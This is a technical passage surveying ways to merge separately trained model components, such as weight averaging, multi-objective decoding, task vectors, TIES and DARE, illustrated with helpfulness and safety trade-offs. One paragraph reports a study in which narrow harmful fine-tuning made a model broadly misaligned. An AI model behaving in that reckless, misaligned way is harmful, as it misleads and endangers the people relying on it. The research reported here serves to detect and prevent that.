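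The mixed training may not explain all of the improvement. Xie and colleagues also move the merged model's weights 10% to 50% further from those of the starting model. This resembles weakening the KL penalty, which can raise reward scores by itself. Reward models and GPT-4 scored the outputs, with no human judges.

Bone Soups also loses some of the independence that makes separate training attractive. Each training run needs every reward model, so a team working on helpfulness can't finish its policy until the harmlessness reward model is ready. If a developer adds another reward later and wants to keep the same scheme, they have to retrain all the policies.

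Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, instead merge the specialists repeatedly during training. Every m steps they average the weights, and each specialist continues from the average. Merging after every step (m = 1) is equivalent to training on the weighted sum of the rewards, and merging only once, at the end, is the same as rewarded soups. In the two-weight example, with gradient steps of size 0.01, merging every 10 steps eventually gives a total penalty of 1.91, and merging every 50 steps gives 3.47. Ghari and colleagues prove a convergence bound for losses that are strongly convex (bowl-shaped). One part of the bound grows with the square of m, but another can shrink as m increases, so they suggest that a moderate value may work best.

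*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studies mixtures, in which an agent picks one of several policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. Two policies are enough if the front is a straight line, since changing how often the agent uses each one reaches every point between them. A front that curves outward also needs intermediate policies. The earlier chemicals question has such a front, because the careful partial answer scores better on both objectives than an even mixture of full answers and refusals.

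Zhang and colleagues measured how far the optimal policies were from the nearest mixture. In a small environment with a curved front, the average gap fell from 0.186 with three policies to almost zero with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with three policies to 0.231 with 15. The evidence is weaker for language models. On the HelpSteer2 preference data, training several policies and choosing among them raised hypervolume from 0.51 to 0.54 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.34 to 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B.

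These gaps don't directly measure what weight averaging loses, because an averaged model can behave in ways that neither specialist does. In the two-weight example, choosing a specialist at random loses 10 in total and averaging their weights loses 5.0, while an intermediate model loses only 1.8.

### Multiplying the probabilities

In the chemicals example, multiplying the two policies' whole-response probabilities gave exactly the policy trained on the average score. The proof that this holds for any weighted average of rewards takes only a few lines. The optimal policy for reward Rᵢ satisfies

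log πᵢ(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Rᵢ(x, y)/β − log Zᵢ(x)

where π₀ and β are the reference policy and the KL penalty's strength, as before, and Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiply each equation by the reward's weight wᵢ and add them up. Since the weights sum to one, log π₀ appears exactly once:

Σ wᵢ log πᵢ(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ wᵢRᵢ(x, y) − Σ wᵢ log Zᵢ(x)

The last term is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Taking exponentials then gives

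π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)/β)

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. The developer can compute it without the reward models because the policies already contain the necessary information.

If the harmlessness policy was trained with half the KL penalty of the helpfulness policy, its reward term is twice as large, so harmlessness counts for twice as much as the developer intended. To get the full sum R₁ + R₂ rather than an average, the developer must divide the product of π₁ and π₂ by the reference policy π₀, because the product counts π₀ twice.

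The KL penalty is essential here. Without it, each specialist always gives its highest-reward response, and its probabilities contain no information about the other responses. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which the first specialist always chooses response 1 and the second always chooses response 2. Only one of the remaining two responses is a good compromise, but the specialists would be the same whichever it was, so no method that uses only their policies can reliably find it.

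Shi and colleagues prove that when the policies are not quite optimal, the combination falls short by at most 2e^C · L in units of β. L is the largest error in any policy's log-probability for a whole response, and C bounds how far the policies are from the reference. This guarantee is weak for long responses, because an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

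### Why one token at a time is only approximate

A language model can't list every possible response, so *multi-objective decoding*, the method of Shi and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities of the next token instead. To match the whole-response product, the probability of a token s after the text so far, h, would have to be

π*(s|h) ∝ π₁(s|h)^w₁ · π₂(s|h)^w₂ · F(h, s)

F(h, s) is the weighted product of the policies' probabilities for a continuation after s, summed over all possible continuations. It equals 1 if the policies assign the same probabilities to every continuation, and is smaller if they differ. The token-by-token method leaves F out because computing it would require going through all the continuations. As a result, the method gives too much probability to tokens after which the policies differ. Adding separately optimal values causes the same error, because it overestimates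 the value of a junction where the two objectives require different turns.

Suppose the full answer in the chemicals example begins "I can", the refusal begins "I cannot", and the careful partial answer begins "Some". Both policies give "I" a probability of 65% and "Some" 35%, so multiplying their next-token probabilities leaves these figures unchanged. But after "I", the helpfulness policy nearly always continues with the full answer and the harmlessness policy with the refusal. F is 0.65 for "I" and 1 for "Some".

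| Response | Whole-response product | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 27% | 33% |
| Careful partial answer | 45% | 35% |
| Refusal | 27% | 33% |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, makes the error worse. After it begins with "I", it can only continue to the full answer or the refusal, so it never produces the partial answer, even though that is the most likely response under the exact product.

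Beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses and compares their total scores, would solve this case. With two beams, the search keeps both "I" and "Some" after the first step, and the partial answer gets the highest total score. Shi and colleagues' algorithm allows beam search, but their main experiments used a single beam. They acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance.

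### Comparing the two in practice

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with rewarded soups on three rewards: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Multi-objective decoding had the higher weighted score at seven of ten settings. With equal weights, it scored 0.44 and rewarded soups scored 0.39, which they report as a 12.8% improvement.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the same nominal weights produce different balances in the two methods. At equal weights, rewarded soups scored 0.49 on helpfulness and 0.22 on harmlessness, while decoding scored 0.15 and 0.50. With averaging coefficients of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.4 for each of the other two rewards, rewarded soups also reaches an equally weighted score of 0.44. Xie and colleagues compared whole fronts and found the two methods nearly level. Decoding had a hypervolume of 1.08 and rewarded soups 1.06 for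 helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1.09 and 1.12 respectively for helpfulness and humour.

The humour specialist alone has an equally weighted score of 0.66, higher than either combination. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns reward minus the KL penalty. When rewards conflict, their average varies less across responses than each reward does, so the combined policy stays closer to the reference and gets less reward. A developer who wants a stronger effect can raise the combined policy to a power k > 1 and multiply the result by π₀^(1 − k), which is equivalent to dividing the penalty by k. The final step of Bone Soups does something similar with the weights.

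Decoding requires only a shared tokenizer, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and produced less toxic text. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone. The three models didn't share a reference policy, so the proof of optimality doesn't apply.

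The main drawback of decoding is the computation and memory it requires. Three policies of equal size take about three times the computation of one. At two bytes per parameter, three 7-billion-parameter models also need 42 gigabytes of memory for their weights, compared with 14 for a merged model. If the policies are adapters on the same frozen model, they can share most of that memory, but each still needs its own pass through the network. Shi and colleagues suggest using small specialists to steer one large model, by multiplying the large model's probabilities by those of the specialists and dividing by those of the small starting model.

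Averaging the models' weights suits a developer who wants to serve one model with a fixed balance. The developer can also test the merged model like any other. Combining the models during decoding is more useful when the balance has to change between users or requests, because this only requires changing a few numbers rather than loading new weights. It also has the stronger theoretical justification, but only for whole responses.

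A developer can check an averaged model against decoding before deploying it. If the specialists differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights gives the same token probabilities as decoding. Rame and colleagues show that when other layers differ, averaging the weights still approximates averaging the models' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. The developer can therefore run both methods on a sample of prompts and compare their token probabilities. If the probabilities are close, the averaged model loses little compared with decoding and needs less compute. If they are not, the developer has to score the responses, because either method could be further from the best policy.

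## Training adapters and task vectors so that they can be added

Averaging weights works best when the specialists' weights have stayed close together. A developer who hasn't trained the specialists yet can influence how close they stay, and can also try to confine each specialist's changes to the inputs that need them. Most of the evidence concerns skills, such as recognizing traffic signs or solving mathematics problems. It applies only partly to values, because two values often apply to the same request.

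### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, on each of eight classification tasks, including car models, textures, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. They then added task vectors to the original weights, scaling them all by a single coefficient λ chosen on validation images. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided the accuracy on each task by that of the copy fine-tuned for it. Models built from two vectors kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained jointly on all eight datasets kept 99.4%.

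The joint model shows that the tasks themselves hardly compete. Of the 8.8 points that addition lost, about 8.2 were therefore interference.

These percentages overstate how well addition works, because CLIP could already do part of each task before fine-tuning. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% on the smallest CLIP model and from 64.4% to 85.1% on the largest. Ilharco and colleagues' specialists averaged 90.2% and 94.0% on the same two models, so addition recovered about 55% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the small model and 70% on the large one.

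Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

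Raising the fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, hurt the sum of two vectors more than it hurt the specialists. Vectors saved after a few hundred steps added about as well as the final ones.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, interprets task vectors as approximate gradients, which helps to explain why short, gentle fine-tuning adds well. Suppose two teams each take one step of gradient descent from the same weights. Their task vectors are −ηg₁ and −ηg₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses and η is the learning rate. The sum of these vectors is exactly the step that joint training would take on both losses together. After a second step the results no longer match. They differ by about

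η² · (H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

where H₁ and H₂ describe the curvature of the losses. The term H₁g₂ measures how much a step on task 2 changes the gradient for task 1. Joint training responds to this change at every step, but separate teams never see it, and the discrepancy grows as they train for longer.

### The condition for adding vectors

Weight disentanglement, in which each vector affects only its own task's inputs, has an exact definition. For two tasks, the merged model's output f must satisfy

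f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) for every input x of task 1

and the same with the roles reversed for task 2. On inputs that belong to neither task, the merged model must behave like the starting model.

The *disentanglement error* measures how much two task vectors interfere with each other. It is the share of task 1's inputs on which the merged model and the model with τ₁ alone predict differently, plus the corresponding share for task 2. If the predictions differ on 3% of digits and 5% of satellite photographs, the error is 0.08. For CLIP, the error was small near the starting weights and grew once the strengths exceeded 1. A low error doesn't mean the vectors are useful, since a vector of zeros doesn't affect the other task either.

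Pretraining makes this separation possible. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, which averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the sum of their task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

The definition assumes that no input belongs to both tasks. This is true of digits and satellite photographs, but the earlier question about household chemicals concerns both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both vectors ought to change the answer, so it makes no sense to require that one of them leave it alone. A more suitable requirement for shared inputs is that the two changes add up. This happens if the network's logits z are a linear function of its weights near the starting point:

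z(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = z(x; θ₀) + λ₁ · (change due to τ₁) + λ₂ · (change due to τ₂)

When λ₁ and λ₂ sum to one, a linear model gives the same next-token probabilities as multi-objective decoding, because the logits add. It has the same token-by-token error but doesn't require running both policies.

Theory gives some reason to expect large models to be nearly linear. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) analyse a simplified transformer that starts from pretrained weights. They prove that the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the network's width, so a network four times as wide has about half the error. They also derive the same disentanglement condition from this. But the proof requires the learning rate to fall as the network gets wider, and it doesn't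 establish how wide the network must be for the approximation to be good enough.

### Orthogonal weights with overlapping effects

Even a perfectly linear model can suffer interference, as a single layer shows. The simplest possible adapter has rank one and adds the matrix pqᵀ to the layer's weights. For an input activation x, this changes the output by

p · (q·x)

The vector q determines which inputs trigger the update and how strongly, and p determines what the update does to the output. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that in a one-layer model, the smallest rank-one update that changes a single fact has q pointing along the activation the prompt produces and p equal to the new answer minus the old one.

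Suppose a layer produces two scores, one for refusing and one for answering, and both start at zero. A dangerous request produces the activation (1, 0) and an everyday request produces (0.6, 0.8). The safety team trains the smallest update that raises the refusal score by 2 on the dangerous request, and the helpfulness team trains the smallest update that raises the answer score by 1.5 on the everyday request.

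The cosine between two rank-one updates is the cosine between their p vectors times the cosine between their q vectors. Here the p vectors are orthogonal because one update changes only the refusal score and the other changes only the answer score. The cosine between the updates is 0 × 0.6 = 0, so the weight changes are orthogonal too. But the activations overlap, so each update also changes the output on the other team's request.

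| Request | Updates | Refusal score | Answer score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Helpfulness only | 0 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Everyday | Both | 1.2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Dangerous | Safety only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Dangerous | Both | 2 | 0.9 | 75% |

The merged layer refuses everyday requests more often and also answers dangerous ones more often. Because the layer is linear, the two updates' effects on the scores add exactly, but the model is worse at both tasks. This is interference, since other weights would give both teams what they want. If the safety update used q = (1, −0.75) and the helpfulness update used q = (0, 1.25), each would have its full effect on its own request and none on the other.

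The cosine between these better updates is also zero, so it can't be used to tell them apart from the original pair. They are 25% longer. The smallest safety update responds to everything in the dangerous request's activation, including the part shared with everyday requests. An update that responds only to the difference needs larger weights to have the same effect. The smallest update therefore isn't always the one that adds best, although keeping updates small generally helps. The safety team needs some information about everyday requests to find the better update.

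Some training methods make an adapter's input directions, the rows of its matrix A, orthogonal to those of other adapters. This is more relevant than the cosine between whole updates, but it may stop only one of two updates from interfering with the other. If the helpfulness update keeps q = (0.6, 0.8) and the safety team chooses an orthogonal q, the safety update no longer affects everyday requests, but the helpfulness update still raises the answer score on dangerous ones. The safety adapter can learn to compensate if it trains second, with the helpfulness adapter switched on, but not if the two train in parallel.

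*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) tested such a method, O-LoRA, by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts in sequence, with a new adapter for each. The penalty had little overlap to remove. The average overlap between the adapters' input directions, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), was 0.0076 without the penalty and 0.0029 with it. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, too small a difference to establish a benefit over three runs.

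The training data made a far larger difference. In the main version of the experiment, without O-LoRA, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly when each fact's training data repeated the same statement, and 46% when the data contained 24 varied examples of each fact. In a further test, varying the examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 38 percentage points, whereas varying the earlier fact's own examples made no clear difference. One team's poor choice of data can therefore damage another team's component, even if the two adapters hardly overlap. These adapters were trained one after another, so the result may not fully apply to adapters that teams train separately and then add.

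Restricting the weights can also fail where restricting the activations works. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Nadaf identified directions in the model's activations that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left the share at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in the matched control. However, removing them from the activations also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method cannot yet preserve that behaviour while blocking the broader misalignment.

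### Linearized training

If linear behaviour helps, a developer can impose it. Linearized fine-tuning replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

The Jacobian J(x), evaluated at θ₀, measures how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. It stays fixed during training, and only τ changes.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first tested whether ordinary fine-tuning already works this way. When they put the task vectors from ordinary CLIP specialists into the linear approximation, accuracy on the specialists' own tasks dropped considerably, so ordinary fine-tuning had made use of the network's nonlinearity. They then trained new specialists in the linear approximation. The table shows average accuracy after adding all eight vectors, with the share of the corresponding single-task accuracy in brackets.

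| Method | Smallest CLIP model | Largest CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary training | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary vectors in the linear approximation | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Linearized training | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The third row has a higher share than ordinary training but lower accuracy, because the linear approximation adds these vectors well but performs each task badly. Linearized training improves both share and accuracy, though its advantage in accuracy is smaller for the largest model, at 3.4 points compared with 5.1. It also improves subtraction. With the smallest model, subtracting a task's linearized vector reduced accuracy on that task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors, while accuracy on a control task was about the same.

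Even so, the linearized sum lost about 15% of single-task accuracy on the smallest model. The loss probably has the same cause as in the one-layer example, where each vector also affects the output on other tasks' inputs. Nonlinearity can't be the cause, because this model is linear by construction.

### Penalizing side effects

In a linearized model, the effect of task 2's vector on an input x from task 1 is simply J(x)τ₂, scaled by the vector's strength. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, describe a penalty that Yoshida and colleagues introduced in 2025, which adds the squared size of this effect to the training loss:

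representation drift = average over task 1's inputs of ‖J(x)τ₂‖²

In the one-layer example, the original safety update changes the refusal score on everyday requests by 1.2, so its drift is 1.44. A strong enough penalty would push the update towards q = (1, −0.75), which has no drift.

The team training τ₂ needs task 1's data to compute this average, and privacy rules or storage limits may prevent the teams from sharing it. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) avoids the problem by rewriting the average as

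τ₂ᵀ G₁ τ₂, where G₁ = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Task 1's team can compute G₁ once and share it in place of the data. The full matrix is too large for this, with about 280 trillion entries for a single 4,096-by-4,096 layer. The method approximates each layer's part of G₁ with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's input activations and one for the gradients at its output. Together, these have about 34 million entries for the same layer.

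Sommariva and colleagues point out that this approach requires the developer to know every task in advance, because adding a task later means retraining all the old vectors to protect it. They instead compute one matrix from a broad reference dataset, using a sample of ImageNet-21k for image models and 100,000 passages of web text for language models. Each team then tries to keep the model's behaviour on this data unchanged.

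A reference dataset works well for a narrow component, such as one that refuses requests about a particular weapon. It works less well for honesty or tone, which should affect nearly every response, because the penalty then discourages the intended change as well as the side effects. For these traits, the developer would have to decide which aspects of the response should stay the same and penalize changes only in those.

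According to Sommariva and colleagues, linearized models take about twice the computation of ordinary models in both training and use, and may perform worse on individual tasks. Their method, DELTA, therefore trains an ordinary model alongside a linearized one. The ordinary model learns the task while matching the linearized model's activations in the last hidden layer. It has to match them at reduced strengths as well as at full strength, so if half the linearized vector produces half the change, half the ordinary vector should too.

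This alone doesn't guarantee that two vectors will add. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights that both start at zero. Raising either weight alone changes nothing, so both updates look perfectly linear, but raising both changes the output. Sommariva and colleagues checked for such interactions by measuring the disentanglement error on several pairs of tasks, and found it much lower than for ordinary fine-tuning. They also report that the ordinary model ended up better than its linearized teacher. Running it takes no more compute than running any other fine-tuned model, but training takes more because both models have to learn together.

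### Reinforcement learning and the size of the update

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes the better of the model's own answers more likely. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how well models trained each way merge. They trained specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, merged them in pairs, and measured how much of each specialist's accuracy the merged model lost. With TIES, a merge rule that removes small changes and resolves conflicting signs, supervised specialists lost 19% on average and reinforcement-learning specialists lost 7.1%. With plain averaging, the losses were closer, at 22% and 17% respectively.

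| Task | Size of weight change, supervised | Size of weight change, reinforcement | Loss under TIES, supervised | Loss under TIES, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.50 | 0.78 | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Code | 7.75 | 0.71 | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Instruction following | 4.83 | 0.64 | 25% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | not reported | not reported | 58% | 24% |
| Ranking documents | not reported | not reported | 2.7% | 4.7% |

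Reinforcement learning's advantage comes mainly from instruction following and puzzles. On ranking, the supervised specialists lost less. Reinforcement learning also changed the weights far less, so the table doesn't show whether its updates point in better directions or are just smaller.

The size of the weight changes alone could account for a large difference between the two training methods, because the bound on the loss from averaging grows with the squared distance between the specialists. If the mathematics and code vectors are at right angles, that squared distance is about 102 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.1 for reinforcement learning. The supervised results also fit this explanation. When Ren and colleagues merged only the mathematics, code and instruction specialists, instruction following lost the most (28.7%) and was merged with the two specialists whose weights had changed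 most, while code lost the least (5.5%) and was merged with the two whose weights had changed least. But three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

Ren and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that reinforcement learning also reduces conflict between tasks, but most of it, too, depends on the size of the updates. Their "conflict norm" multiplies two updates weight by weight and measures the entries where their signs differ. Given the norms in the table, it would be about 90 times smaller for the mathematics and code updates from reinforcement learning even if they had the same directions as the supervised ones. When each specialist's weights were moved towards the merged model, the supervised specialists got worse and the reinforcement learning specialists hardly changed, but the supervised specialists had much further to move. Better evidence comes from counting how often two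 updates have opposite signs, since this doesn't depend on their size. Reinforcement learning produced fewer such conflicts, especially among the largest changes.

The supervised and reinforcement-learning specialists differed in other ways. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following before reinforcement learning began, so a specialist in one of these areas could still have the shared starting model's skills if merging weakened it. This fine-tuning did not include puzzles, on which the reinforcement-learning specialist lost 24% under TIES. It lost 56% under plain averaging, which halves each vector, not much less than the supervised specialist's 65%. Reinforcement learning also used different data for instruction following and a learning rate of one millionth, a fifth of the supervised rate.

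Ren and colleagues did not merge specialists that had the same starting model and weight changes of equal size, which would have separated these explanations. Smaller updates and the prepared starting model could plausibly explain most of the advantage, though the sign counts suggest that the direction of the updates also contributes. Larger models lose less when merged, whichever kind of training is used. With plain averaging on three tasks, supervised specialists lost 18.2% at 3 billion parameters and 5.6% at 24 billion, while reinforcement-learning specialists lost 7.6% and 1.7%.

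It is also unclear how far the result applies to values. All of Ren and colleagues' tasks had answers that a program could check. They argue that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as it converges, because each update is proportional to the response's advantage, and advantages shrink once nearly all responses receive the same reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and the normalization used in GRPO, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of successful responses. This average falls from 1 at 50% success to 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%.

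A learned reward model for helpfulness gives continuous scores, which seldom tie. GRPO divides them by their spread, however narrow. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average size of the advantage stays at about 0.8 throughout training, so the updates don't fade as they would if the scores tied. A developer training value components with such a reward would have to rely on a KL penalty, a low learning rate or early stopping to keep the updates small.

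### Failures of addition

Adapters trained on related skills can interfere badly when added together. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) trained one adapter for Gemma-3-4B on number theory and another on counting and probability. Adding only the number theory vector, at 80% strength and to 14 of the model's 34 layers, raised accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4% in number theory and from 61.3% to 67.0% in algebra. Adding both vectors at full strength cut algebra accuracy to about 50% and eliminated the gain in number theory. With the counting and probability vector at half strength, most of the number theory gain remained.

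Lei and colleagues tried more than 30 configurations, so the improvement from the best one is probably somewhat overstated. The fall in algebra, 11 percentage points on 1,187 problems, is harder to dismiss. They attribute it to overlap between the two vectors. Both adapters may have learned the same general changes, such as how to set out a solution, so that adding them applied those changes twice. Even on its own, the number theory vector was less effective at 120% strength than at 80%. If so, the developer should reduce the vectors' combined strength rather than look for opposing signs.

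Addition can also preserve two facts without connecting them. Chen and colleagues used invented relationships to train one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then asked where a person's spouse lives. For example, if one adapter was trained on the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk and the other on the fact that Frosk lives in London, the right answer for Zint is London.

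Their one-layer proof explains why adding the adapters fails. The update for London responds to the activation for "Frosk lives in", but the question mentions Zint, not Frosk. The question therefore only partly triggers each update, and the output mixes the two stored answers. Nothing in the layer uses the first answer to look up the second. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to weighted averages and to methods that choose between adapters for each input.

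A deeper network could in principle do the two steps in different layers, or write out the first answer before looking up the second. Chen and colleagues tested this with models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, combining the adapters by averaging them or by routing each token to the most relevant ones. With the two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%, even when they prompted the models to reason step by step. Accuracy improved only when they included a third adapter trained directly on where people's spouses live, and the improvement was not reliable in smaller models or with unfamiliar names.

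A safety component may depend on the same kind of connection. Suppose one team trains an adapter on the fact that a new compound is toxic, and another team trains an adapter to warn users about toxic substances. Each adapter could pass its own tests, but the combined model might still explain how to handle the compound without warning that it is toxic. The developer would need training examples that combine the fact with the warning behavior, which neither team would have produced on its own.

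## Choosing a rule for merging weights

One way to merge task vectors is to add them at full strength. Other rules try to remove particular conflicts between the vectors, and most use only the weights. Suppose component A changes three of a model's weights by (0.9, −0.1, 0.5) and component B changes the same weights by (−0.3, 0.02, 0.7). Three common rules merge these changes differently.

| Rule | Merged change |
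|---|---|
| Average | (0.3, −0.04, 0.6) |
| Plain sum | (0.6, −0.08, 1.2) |
| TIES, keeping two entries of each vector | (0.9, 0, 0.6) |

### Averaging and scaled addition

The average and the sum differ only in scale, with λ at ½ for the average and 1 for the sum, so a developer who tunes λ is already choosing between them. Averaging guards against overshooting by leaving the third weight between the two specialists' values, whereas the sum moves it by 1.2, further than either team tested. But averaging also weakens a change that only one component needs, to half its strength in a merge of two and a twelfth in a merge of twelve. Raising λ restores that strength but also enlarges the combined change wherever components overlap. Under both rules, the opposite changes to the first weight partly cancel.

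### TIES

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces a three-step rule to deal with two sources of dilution when task vectors are averaged. First, most entries in a task vector are small and do little for their own task, but averaging them with another vector's important entries shrinks those entries. Second, entries with opposite signs cancel.

1. Trim. Keep the largest entries of each vector and set the rest to zero. A becomes (0.9, 0, 0.5) and B becomes (−0.3, 0, 0.7).
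2. Elect a sign. Add up the trimmed entries for each weight and take the sign of the total. The totals are 0.6 and 1.2, so both signs are positive.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the entries with the elected sign, ignoring zeros. The first weight gets 0.9 from A alone, and the third gets 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the starting weights. This method keeps A's large change to the first weight in full and doesn't double the shared change to the third.

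TIES has removed B's change of −0.3 to the first weight. If that change carried a safety behaviour, the behaviour is gone too, and the merged weights contain no record of it. A developer can measure how much of each vector the rule removes, which here is 16% of B's squared length and 1% of A's. B is therefore the component to test first, although these figures don't identify any lost behaviour.

The election favours vectors with a larger norm. If B's team had trained for longer and produced a vector with four times the norm, (−1.2, 0.08, 2.8), the total for the first weight would be −0.3. TIES would then erase A's entry and return (−1.2, 0, 1.65). Trimming doesn't have this bias, because it ranks entries within each vector. Norms can differ a great deal in practice. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the supervised mathematics specialist's weight change was about ten times as large as that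 of the instruction-following specialist trained with reinforcement learning. In a merge of those two, the mathematics vector would set the sign of most entries where they disagree, regardless of which skill mattered more.

Yadav and colleagues found that TIES usually beat simpler rules when they tuned λ on validation data. On eight image tasks with a small CLIP model, averaging reached 65.8%, scaled addition 70.1% and TIES 73.6%. On seven language tasks with T5-large, the figures were 59.6%, 73.3% and 76.9%. Joint training reached 88.9% on the image tasks and 88.1% on the language tasks, so TIES closed only a small part of the gap between scaled addition and joint training.

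The TIES paper also reports how well merging would work with perfect sign choices. Merging small adapters with TIES gave 66.4% accuracy. Taking the signs from a jointly trained model instead of electing them raised accuracy to 72.0%, close to the joint model's own 73.1%. Choosing the right signs evidently matters a lot, but a developer who already has the joint model doesn't need the merge.

### DARE

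DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, A might become (1.8, −0.2, 0) and B (0, 0, 1.4). The aim is to reduce collisions. At p = 0.9, two vectors both keep a given entry only 1% of the time.

DARE's rescaling preserves each entry's expected value, so the expected sum of two DARE vectors equals the sum of the original vectors. DARE alone therefore removes no conflict on average. It adds noise, which largely cancels out when a layer combines thousands of small changes. Developers often follow DARE with TIES, which resolves sign conflicts.

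The noise does more harm when the changes are large, since each surviving entry is multiplied by ten at p = 0.9. *GLOBA* (Liu, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that DARE performed poorly on a 7-billion-parameter coding model for this reason. A developer should also test several random draws, because a behaviour that depends on a few weights might survive one draw and not the next.

### Rules based on singular values

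TIES and DARE treat a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Singular value decomposition instead writes a layer's update as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v determines which inputs trigger a piece, each u determines its effect on the output, and the singular value σ is its strength. A few pieces usually account for most of an update. Crisostomi traces this to the gradients, which are also low-rank.

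TSV-Merge (TSV-M) is designed to remove overlap between these directions. When merging T components, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each update's pieces. It then replaces all the input directions with the closest orthogonal set, and does the same for the output directions.

In the earlier one-layer example, the safety update responded to the direction (1, 0) and the helpfulness update to (0.6, 0.8), and each interfered with requests meant for the other. TSV-M rotates each direction 18 degrees away from the other, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

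| Chance of refusal | One team's update alone | Plain sum | TSV-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | 18% | 43% | 31% |
| Dangerous request | 88% | 75% | 81% |

TSV-M recovers about half of the loss without any data. The rest remains even though the two updates now have orthogonal inputs and orthogonal outputs. Liu and colleagues prove that such updates cannot cancel each other's outputs, and describe them as conflict-free. But an everyday request still partly triggers the safety update, because the request's activation overlaps with both input directions.

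KnOTS applies a similar idea to LoRA adapters. It expresses them in a shared set of directions, and a developer can then merge them with a rule such as TIES. *DC-Merge* also uses shared directions, but first makes the singular values of each update more equal so that weaker components survive the merge. On eight image tasks with adapters, scaled addition retained 61.7% of the specialists' accuracy. Equalizing the singular values alone raised this to 69.1%, using shared directions alone raised it to 68.1%, and doing both raised it to 73.8%.

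Smoothing also changes what a component does. If a safety update has three pieces with strengths 8, 1 and 1, full smoothing sets each to 3.3. The main piece loses more than half its strength, and the two weak ones, which may be noise, more than triple. *Iso-C*, a related rule, applies full smoothing after adding the vectors.

### Rankings on separate image tasks

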